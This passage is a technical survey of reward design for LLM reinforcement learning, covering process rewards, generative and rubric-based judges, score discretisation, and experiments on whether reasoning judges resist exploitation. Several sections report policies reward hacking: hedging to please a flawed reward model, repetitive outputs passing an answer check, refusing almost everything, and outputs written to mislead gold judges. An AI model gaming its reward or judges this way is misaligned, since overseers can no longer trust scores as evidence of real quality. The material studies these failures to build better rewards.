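Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add process scores to the outcome advantage on every problem, but first subtract the wrong answers' average process score from each wrong answer's score. If each answer's process score is the average of its step scores, the flawed, filler and empty rice answers would get −0.26, −0.09 and +0.36 after the subtraction. Wrong answers can still score differently from one another, but on average they get no bonus.

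The method's name is PROGRS. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update. In fact it also changes the average update, because for $G$ sampled responses

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\,:\,y_i\ \text{wrong}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big] = G\, \nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

and the right-hand side is generally not zero. A bonus shared by all wrong answers makes wrong answers more likely, and the subtraction removes that effect.

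This may explain why the subtraction mattered so much. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and eight responses per problem, accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.9% with the subtraction and 67.8% without it, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards alone. Subtracting one average from both right and wrong answers also worked poorly. With four responses per problem, accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for the version that adjusts only wrong answers. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) lists normalisation among the choices that affect how process and outcome rewards combine, along with the level of credit assignment and the treatment of groups with identical rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored higher than an outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%).

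#### Using only the location of the first mistake

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues use the process reward model only to find the first mistake in a wrong answer, the task that ProcessBench measures, and ignore the size of the step scores. Correct answers get a reward of 1, the correct beginning of a wrong answer gets a smaller reward $\alpha$, and everything from the mistake onwards gets zero. Training then subtracts the group's average reward.

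Wrong answers often begin with correct steps worth keeping. Of 3,000 wrong answers sampled during training, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps on average. On AIME 2025, a policy failed all 32 attempts at some questions, but it solved eight of them at least once when it continued from a correct beginning. Part of that success may come from extra attempts, since the researchers sampled 32 continuations from each beginning.

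If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the first two steps of the flawed rice answer earn 0.5 each and the last earns 0. The filler and empty answers contain no mistakes, so as the formula stands they earn 0.5 at every step. Extra filler no longer increases the reward, but the formula doesn't discourage either answer when every answer in the group is wrong.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a simple tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, their reward reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in the tree's depth to roughly proportional to that depth. The gain will be smaller in practice because real process reward models sometimes misidentify the step where the first mistake occurs. In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed both outcome-only training and earlier ways of using step scores on several maths benchmarks.

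#### Limits of the answer check

Step scores have also helped a code-repair agent. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compares two runs that continued from the same checkpoint with the same outcome reward. The run that also weighted each step by a process score produced more correct repairs and took shorter routes to them. Because the runs shared a starting point, this is fairly direct evidence that adding step scores to an outcome reward can help outside mathematics.

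Yang and colleagues warn that every term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to hack. But an answer check is also a proxy, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer can encourage policies to guess or fabricate their reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues ran into a related problem with PURE when they doubled the process rewards in a run that also used answer checks. At step 361, the answer check began to accept some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and the process reward model did not penalise them. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the outcome reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector missed.

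## Generating a reward for each response by written judgement

Most requests for advice, explanation or writing have no answer key, so a rule can't score the responses. Developers can instead use a generative reward model, which writes a judgement of each response and ends it with a score. They can also have the model write several judgements of the same response and average the scores.

### Why a second judgement adds information

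A scalar reward model is a fixed function. If it gives the fridge answer 1.5 once, it gives it 1.5 every time, and averaging a hundred runs changes nothing. A generative reward model samples its text, so one judgement may concentrate on the arithmetic and another on the storage advice. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, write the probability of a critique $c$ followed by a score $s$ as

$$p(c, s \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x, y, c)$$

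The ideal score would average over every critique the model might write. We can't compute that average directly, but we can estimate it by sampling critiques and averaging their scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $k$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$.

Averaging several judgements of the same answer reduces a judge's random error but not its bias. Suppose a judge's scores average 7 for the fridge answer, which is the better one, and 6 for the counter answer, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. If we treat the scores as continuous, one judgement of each answer ranks them correctly 68% of the time. Averaging eight judgements of each raises this to 91%, and averaging 32 raises it to 99.6%. But if the judge overrates confident statements, so that the fridge answer averages 6 and the counter answer 7, the chance of a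 correct ranking falls from 32% with one judgement to 9% with eight and 0.4% with 32.

A judge that gives its verdict without writing anything first can also vote repeatedly, but there is less to gain, because a single pass already yields the probability of each verdict and a majority of many votes only converges on the likelier one. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), using five votes instead of one raised such a judge's accuracy from 67.21% to 67.43% on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with difficult chat comparisons. A judge that wrote out its evaluation gained a little more, from 69.80% to 70.50%. On a test of precise instruction-following, however, voting raised the accuracy of the judge without written evaluations from 35.94% to 41.56%.

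### How DeepSeek-GRM produces a score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed DeepSeek-GRM so that repeated judgements would differ in useful ways. Its main version has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma 2. The model reads a prompt with one or more responses and writes principles, which are criteria specific to that prompt. It then writes a critique of each response and scores it with a whole number from 1 to 10. For the rice question, the principles might be a correct quantity, food safety and clarity. The model might criticise the counter answer for leaving rice out for two days, and score it 4 and the fridge answer 9.

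Models don't automatically write good principles. When GPT-4o used its own, its accuracy on Chat Hard fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma 2 scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the known preferences for the test items, so these gains indicate what better principles could achieve, but the filter is not itself a usable method.

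Training therefore covers the principles and critiques together, and begins with *rejective fine-tuning*. An existing model writes three judgements of each example in a preference dataset. Liu and colleagues discard any judgement that gives the wrong response the top score, and drop examples the model judged correctly all three times as too easy. DeepSeek-GRM learns to imitate the remaining judgements. To get usable judgements of hard examples, Liu and colleagues also sample one judgement with the better response named in the prompt. The model took shortcuts in some of these hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

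The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the judge is the policy. If response $j$ is the preferred one and $S_i$ is the score for response $i$, a judgement earns

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \ne j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tie for first place earns −1, so training pushes the judge to separate responses. Liu and colleagues used a fairly strong KL penalty of 0.08 because the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of comparison with weaker penalties.

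To use more computation, they sample $k$ judgements, each with its own principles, and add up the scores:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

The responses are shuffled before each judgement so that position bias doesn't accumulate across votes. Each vote is an integer from 1 to 10, so the total of $k$ votes lies between $k$ and $10k$ and has $9k+1$ possible values. That is 10 values for one vote, 73 for eight and 289 for 32.

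Some votes are based on poor principles or mistaken critiques. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a scalar model, the *meta reward model*, to predict whether a judgement is correct. By default, only the highest-scoring half of the votes counts towards the total.

### What the extra votes achieved

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of comparisons: RewardBench, RMB, and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which cover human preferences and answers that can be checked for correctness. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while the other columns use random sampling.

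| Judge | 1 judgement, greedy | 1 sampled | 8 sampled | 32 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, filtered votes | | | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM without principles | 67.5 | | 68.0 | |
| Critique with a scalar output | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | |
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 | | | |

The rise from 67.9 to 71.0 overstates the value of voting, because part of it only makes up for the harm from random sampling. One greedy judgement already scores 69.9. Compared with that, eight votes add 0.7 points and 32 votes add 1.1. Filtering adds a further 1.8 points at 32 votes. Keeping only the most trusted of the 32 judgements gives 71.5, slightly better than adding up all of them.

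Principles matter more than the number of votes. Without them, eight votes reach 68.0, which is below a single greedy judgement with them.

The critique model CLoud writes a critique and then produces a scalar score through a separate output layer. Voting over eight samples improved it by only 0.3 points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the score hardly varying even when the critique changed a great deal. For voting to be useful, the score therefore has to depend on the text of the critique.

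DeepSeek-GRM did worst on answers that can be checked for correctness. It scored 59.8 on these with one greedy judgement, and using 32 votes raised the score only to 60.4. A scalar model trained on much the same preference data scored 66.7. DeepSeek-GRM scored 91.6 when given the correct answer for reference, so its difficulty was working out the right answer.

DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model used as a judge without special training, scored 84.9% on a sample of 300 RewardBench comparisons, while DeepSeek-GRM's greedy judgements scored 86.0% on the full set. Liu and colleagues conclude that long reasoning does not significantly improve a general reward model, but this is weak evidence because a sample of 300 has a standard error of about two points. The two models differed more within subjects. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6% on reasoning, against 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, but 73.3% on safety,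 against 88.0%.

Liu and colleagues also compared voting with using a larger judge. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% on RewardBench with 32 votes, while a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% with a single judgement. However, the larger version had far less training as a judge and no reinforcement learning. It also uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 32 judgements by the smaller model take over twenty times as much computation as one by the larger model, if all the judgements are equally long.

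### Reasoning at length about two responses

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives a better test of whether reasoning helps a judge. The judge reads a prompt and two responses, writes a long chain of thought and names the better response, with no ties allowed. It starts from a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. GRPO then trains it with a reward of +1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 for choosing the other. The reward depends only on the verdict, so nobody has to supply examples of good judgements.

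The researchers trained a second judge from the same starting model on the same data, but had it give its verdict immediately. The table gives RewardBench accuracy.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, immediate | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| 32 billion, immediate | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
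| 32 billion, reasoning | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |
| 32 billion, reasoning, 16 votes | 96.1 | 81.4 | 91.6 | 98.6 | 91.9 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on reasoning questions by 10.5 points for the smaller judge and 7.4 for the larger one. In other categories it raised accuracy slightly or lowered it, with the clearest drops for the larger judge on Chat Hard and the smaller one on safety. DeepSeek-R1 had shown a similar pattern. It is less obvious what a judge should work out when choosing which of two polite refusals people prefer than when judging answers to reasoning questions.

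Skywork-Reward, a leading scalar model, had the best overall score on RewardBench, at 94.3%. But it did worse than the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge at picking a correct answer from 32 candidates on three sets of science, maths and general-knowledge questions. Skywork-Reward averaged 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for the judge and 79.7% for the same judge with five votes per comparison. Some of the judge's lead may come from its training data, which included pairs of right and wrong answers labelled by a rule.

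Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, so if a judge only compares pairs, its verdicts must be converted into scores. One way is to compare every response with every other and convert the wins into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rest on the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. For eight responses this takes 28 comparisons. A knockout tournament finds the best response in seven but doesn't rate the others. For best-of-n selection, the knockout is nearly as accurate. On MATH problems with eight candidate solutions, it picked a correct one 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for Elo ratings.

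### Rewriting the response instead of judging it

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, had a reward model write a corrected response and took the reward from the corrections. The training data are ordinary preference pairs. Given the rejected response, the model learns to write the chosen one. Given the chosen response, it learns to copy it. With $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

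$$-\log P(y_c \mid x, y_r) \;-\; \log P(y_c \mid x, y_c)$$

During PPO, the reward model reads the policy's response and writes its own version. If the two versions first differ at token $j$, and $\hat y_t$ is the token that the reward model would write after the policy's own text up to $t-1$, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } t < j \\ -1 & \text{if } t \ge j \text{ and } \hat y_t \ne y_t \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } t \ge j \text{ and } \hat y_t = y_t \end{cases}$$

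For the counter answer, a good reward model would copy the arithmetic, so each arithmetic token earns +1. It might then begin the last sentence with "Put" where the policy wrote "Leftover", so "Leftover" earns -1. Given "Leftover", it might continue with "cooked rice keeps for two days", which earns 0, and then "in the fridge", so "on the counter" also loses reward. The penalty for "Leftover" shows a weakness of the method, which penalises a harmless difference in wording as much as a dangerous one.

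The positive rewards were essential. Policies trained with penalties alone learned to give empty responses, which avoid penalties because they contain no tokens for the reward model to change. A 2-billion-parameter model did this in 68.5% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 86%.

Policies trained with both kinds of reward won 76.9% of comparisons against policies trained with an ordinary scalar reward model. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the figure is an average over three tasks and two model sizes. Zhou and colleagues also tested adding up the same token rewards into one score per response. That version won 73.5% on average, so most of the benefit came from the new way of training the reward model rather than from where its rewards were placed.

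The method also reduced two common forms of over-optimisation. In dialogue summaries, PPO with a scalar reward increased the length of the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs from 147 to 164, while token rewards left it at 145. In safety training with the scalar reward, the same model learned to refuse almost everything, and its score from a separate helpfulness model fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With token rewards, the score fell only to −4.03, and GPT-4 still judged the resulting policy safer than the one trained with the scalar reward.

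### Criteria written in advance

DeepSeek-GRM generates new principles for each judgement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one checklist, or rubric, for every response to a given prompt. Before training, a strong language model drafts each rubric from a reference answer, listing 7 to 20 items and marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

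A judge model can check each item separately. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential items, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones. Suppose the four-item checklist for the rice question marks the correct quantity as essential, unsafe storage advice as a pitfall, visible working as important and brevity as optional. The counter answer, which fails only on storage advice, earns 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69. An answer that fails only on quantity earns 0.66. A weighted sum can therefore rank dangerous advice above a harmless arithmetic error unless someone tunes the weights. Alternatively, the judge can be shown the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10.

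Gunjal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The best results came from having the judge use a rubric to give a single score. Compared with a score from 1 to 10 given by the same judge without a rubric, this raised results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini also graded HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from that judge would also score higher on the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is safer evidence because that test has an answer key.

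A further experiment on HealthBench tested the effects of the rubric and the reference answer separately. A plain score from a judge gave 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge could see the reference answer. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with them gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Good criteria can therefore replace a reference answer, though using both works better than using either alone. A fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt did poorly because it left out what each question required.

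*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes later extensions of the approach, including rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind correct maths answers and checklists drawn from the user's instructions when no reference answer exists. The penalties that Baldo and colleagues add during training are in effect rubrics with only negative items. They prompt the model that writes the penalties to prefer one or two precise flaws to several generic ones, and they allow it to return an empty list.

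### Judges in 2026

Written judgement has improved quickly, mostly because the underlying models reason better. In a comparison compiled by Song and colleagues, the best reasoning judges scored between 75 and 77 on PPE's checkable answers, compared with 59.8 for DeepSeek-GRM and 66.7 for the scalar model it was compared against. General models have also overtaken early specialist judges. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 86.4 on five benchmarks and the 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM averaged 65.2, though DeepSeek-V3.2 is much larger.

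Song and colleagues wanted a judge that scores one response at a time, since comparing all pairs becomes expensive as groups grow. Sixteen responses need 120 comparisons but only 16 separate scores. They train the judge on preference pairs by sampling a group of $G$ judgements for each response in the pair. In one version, a judgement that gives the chosen response a score of $s_i^c$ earns the share of the rejected response's scores that it beats:

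$$r_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbb{1}[s_i^c > s_j^r]$$

If the rejected response's scores are 6, 4, 7 and 5, then a judgement that gives the chosen response 8 gets a reward of 1, one that gives it 7 gets 0.75, and one that gives it 5 gets 0.25. Judgements of the rejected response get more reward for scoring it low. The resulting judges did an average of 2.8% better on three benchmarks than earlier judges that score responses separately, and came close to the best pairwise judges.

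How a judge allocates its samples also matters. *CE-RM* (2026) splits judging into two steps, writing criteria and then evaluating the response. With similar total computation, four sets of criteria with two evaluations each worked best, which is consistent with the large effect of principles in DeepSeek-GRM. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) saves computation by having the judge reason only when it is uncertain. *Judging in Latent Space* compresses the evaluation into internal representations instead of words. With five votes, its judge scored 73.00% on Chat Hard, compared with 70.50% for the judge that wrote out its evaluation, so an evaluation doesn't need to be readable to help.

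Scalar models are still useful. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, found that a scalar model with 8 billion parameters chose the preferred response in 69.97% of pairs. A general model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to score a list of responses, did so in 69.77%. The scalar model's rankings were also far more consistent, at 57.95% against 16.34%.

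### How many levels a score can support

Coarse scores often produce ties, so GRPO gets no signal from small differences in quality. *CE-RM* reports that averaging several scores helped most on benchmarks that don't allow for ties. Some of the gain from averaging may therefore come from breaking ties rather than from better judgement.

The number of possible totals also grows faster than the information in them. The table shows the effect of averaging votes from the judge in the first example, whose single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Noise is the standard deviation of the difference between the averages for two equally good responses. The last column divides the nine-point range by the gap that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

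| Votes | Possible totals | Smallest step in the average | Noise | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.12 | about 2 |
| 8 | 73 | 0.125 | 0.75 | about 6 |
| 32 | 289 | 0.031 | 0.375 | about 12 |

Adding up 32 of this judge's votes gives 289 possible totals, but their sum reliably distinguishes only about a dozen levels of quality. With $k$ votes, the number of possible totals grows with $k$, while the number of distinguishable levels grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so most of the totals gained by adding votes separate responses by chance.

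GRPO can turn those chance differences into strong training signals, because it divides them by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good responses with average scores of 8.00, 8.03, 7.97 and 8.00 get advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 8, 10, 6 and 8 would give the same advantages. Purely random differences average out over many prompts, but if they reflect a habit that the judge scores slightly higher, training reinforces it every time.

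*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem oversensitivity. One example prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several equally correct answers. One popular scalar reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

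They propose two measures of a reward model, each with a tolerance $\epsilon$ below which a difference in score counts as a tie. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than $\epsilon$. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses score within $\epsilon$ of each other. Suppose that quality comes in levels one unit apart and that each score is off by a random amount of up to half a unit, uniformly distributed. For responses on neighbouring levels,

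$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

With no tolerance, the better response always wins, so the model gets a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, but two equally good responses never get the same score. A larger tolerance recognises more ties but misses more real differences, and the average accuracy on the two never exceeds 5/6. If there are only two levels of quality, a threshold halfway between them makes both accuracies perfect, because the errors are too small to move a score across it.

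In practice nobody knows where the levels lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by running a scalar model four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units. The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the model is about each response. If response $i$ has an estimated mean of $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, and scores are roughly normal, the chance that two rewards differ by less than $\Delta$ is

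$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method groups responses so that this chance is high for every pair in a group, then replaces each score with its group's rank. Scores of 1.5, 1.4 and 0.4 might become 2, 2 and 1. The extra runs made training about 15% slower.

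Dropout makes a scalar model's output vary, so one could also average its four runs, as with a written judge, but this didn't help. The mean of discriminative ability and specificity fell from 70.8 to 70.7 for one model and from 69.2 to 63.3 for another. Averaging runs helps only if each one adds new information, as a fresh critique can.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested reward hacking by building a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training pairs favoured responses that followed the instructions, but in 20% of them the two responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the favoured one used hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores improved at first, then hedged more and more while following instructions less well. One answered a riddle with "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". Policies trained on grouped scores hedged less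 and kept their accuracy. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

With four existing reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made none significantly worse. However, each comparison had only three runs per method, so even a large drop might not count as significant. In one comparison, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after a single run failed, but the drop was not significant because the failure raised the standard deviation to 28.3. Replacing scores with ranks also makes the gaps between groups equal, so the benefit may not come entirely from having fewer levels.

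Grouping can also discard real differences. On a test with several correct answers per question, grouping raised one model's specificity from 42.4% to 52.5% and lowered its discriminative ability slightly, from 99.2% to 97.4%. But the share of questions on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5%. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that coarser rewards may slow learning.

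Continuous scores don't guarantee fine distinctions either. *RRC* (2026) trained a judge to reason about a response and then used the probability of a positive verdict as the score. After the judge had reasoned, this probability was usually close to 0 or 1, so the scores hardly separated responses of similar quality. Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric-based reward used the same 1-to-10 scale as the plain score it outperformed, so the improvement came from better criteria and not from a finer scale.

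Voting and grouping can be combined, although Viswanathan and colleagues tested grouping only on scalar models. A developer could average 32 votes from a written judge, use the variation among them to estimate the noise, and group responses whose averages differ by less than that noise. Neither averaging nor grouping would correct a bias that most of the votes share.

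## Whether more computation on judging trains a better model

A judge that reasons at length before giving a score often does better on benchmarks such as RewardBench, but it may not train a better policy. A benchmark is a fixed set of responses that were not chosen to expose a particular judge's mistakes. Training keeps producing new responses and reinforces those the judge scores highest, so an error that is rare in the benchmark can become common in the policy's output.

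Suppose a judge correctly scores 99% of a policy's responses at 7, but scores the other 1% at 9 because they share some worthless habit. The error would barely affect the judge's score on a benchmark made from these responses. Under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda = 0.5$, however, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of an overrated response by $e^{2/0.5}$, or about 55, which raises the share of such responses from 1% to 36%. With no penalty, their share rises towards 100%.

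Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges often produced worse policies, which suggests that this happens in practice. Finding out whether extra judge compute improves the trained policy therefore requires training policies with different judges and scoring them by a standard other than the judges' own scores.

### Training with and without a reasoning judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the most thorough experiment of this kind at Meta and Yale. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores.

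The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is called distillation. GRPO then trained them with a reward of

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat s$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the gold judge's. A judge that gave 6 when the gold judge gave 8 earned 0.95, and an invalid score earned −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly. Before it, 5% to 10% of their judgements were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

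Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, normally without a KL penalty. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. KL penalties between 0.001 and 0.1 did not prevent it either, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for PPO.

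With distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, peaked higher than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but both groups got worse after their peaks.

The next table compares these outcomes with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. On this scale, 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. The measure penalises large differences between the judges' scores more than small ones.

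| Judge | Agreement | Policies, as scored by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 8 billion, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept improving |

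Agreement with the gold judge did not predict which judges would resist exploitation. The judge with the highest agreement was a non-reasoning model that used rubrics written by the gold judge for each prompt, but policies still learned to exploit it. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet policies trained with it kept improving.

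Judges trained with GRPO to reason, but without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate, led to the same reward hacking as non-reasoning judges. A Qwen3-4B model used as a judge in its reasoning mode, without fine-tuning, improved the policies only slightly.

### Longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues also ran the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort and distilled each version into an 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column of the table shows how much text each judge would write to score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

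| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement | Tokens per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | 0.35 million |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 1.6 million |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 7.9 million |

More judging effort produced policies with higher gold scores. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards from it sooner and showed the worst reward hacking. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge did better, especially with Qwen2.5, but on average they did worse than those trained with the high-effort judge.

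The high-effort judge differed from the other two in more than the length of its reasoning, so longer reasoning may not be why it was harder to exploit. The gold judge scored the policies at high effort, and the high-effort judge had learned to imitate it at that same setting, while the other two had learned from versions of it that reasoned more briefly. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 against roughly 165,000 for each of the others. Similarity to the gold judge could also explain why the undistilled judges failed, because they reasoned too but had not learned to copy its way of reasoning.

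### A gold judge with errors of its own

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the highest-scoring policies had learned to write outputs that mislead the gold judge. The same outputs also mislead GPT-4.1, the judge they used for the Arena-Hard benchmark.

This changes the meaning of the rising gold scores. We can split a judge's score into the true quality of the response, $q$, an error that the training judge shares with the gold judge, $s$, and an error that the training judge makes alone, $u$:

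$$\text{training score} = q + s + u, \qquad \text{gold score} = q + s$$

If a policy gains reward by raising $u$ at the expense of quality, the gold score falls and the exploitation is visible, but raising $s$ increases both scores. For example, if quality drops from 5 to 3 while the shared error grows from 0 to 5, the gold score rises from 5 to 8. Distillation makes the training judge more like the gold judge, so it shrinks $u$ and may leave raising $s$ as the easiest way to gain reward.

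A falling gold score is therefore good evidence that a policy is exploiting its judge, but a rising one could mean either better answers or a weakness shared by the judge and the gold scorer. The experiment shows convincingly that the non-reasoning judges failed, but does not establish whether the reasoning judges produced better answers or whether the slow gains of the first several hundred steps were real.

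The same caution applies to any study that uses a model as its gold standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own study. Here, even the benchmark scores did not reveal the problem, although they came from a second model with a different prompt and scoring method. Both judges were OpenAI models, which may have made shared errors more likely.

### Policies tested against answer keys

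Checking answers against a key avoids this problem but limits the test to questions with known answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a key to measure the effect of a larger judge. The policies attempted grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and non-reasoning judges, which didn't see the reference answers, rewarded the solutions they considered correct. The table gives results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The policy solved 33% of held-out problems before training.

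| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The larger judges did less harm, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but none of them clearly improved the policy. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, also began and ended at 61% accuracy when trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge. The same training raised its accuracy by 5.4 points when the reward was based on correct answers instead, so the judge was the limiting factor. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with that reward.

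A judge's size only partly explained how many wrong answers it accepted. Wang tested judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families on the smaller policy, and late in training they accepted between 47% and 89% of wrong answers. Most of the accepted answers weren't nonsense. In one, every step was right except the final addition, which gave 31 pictures instead of 41. A judge that worked through the sum might catch that error.

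*Reward Reasoning Model* gives some evidence that judges that reason before giving a verdict can help. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on questions without using reference answers. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared the policy's responses with one another, and the Elo ratings from these comparisons were the rewards. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which have answer keys, improved steadily during training. This is better evidence of real improvement than a rising score from another judge. However, the researchers didn't repeat the run with their judge that doesn't reason first, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the judge's reasoning.

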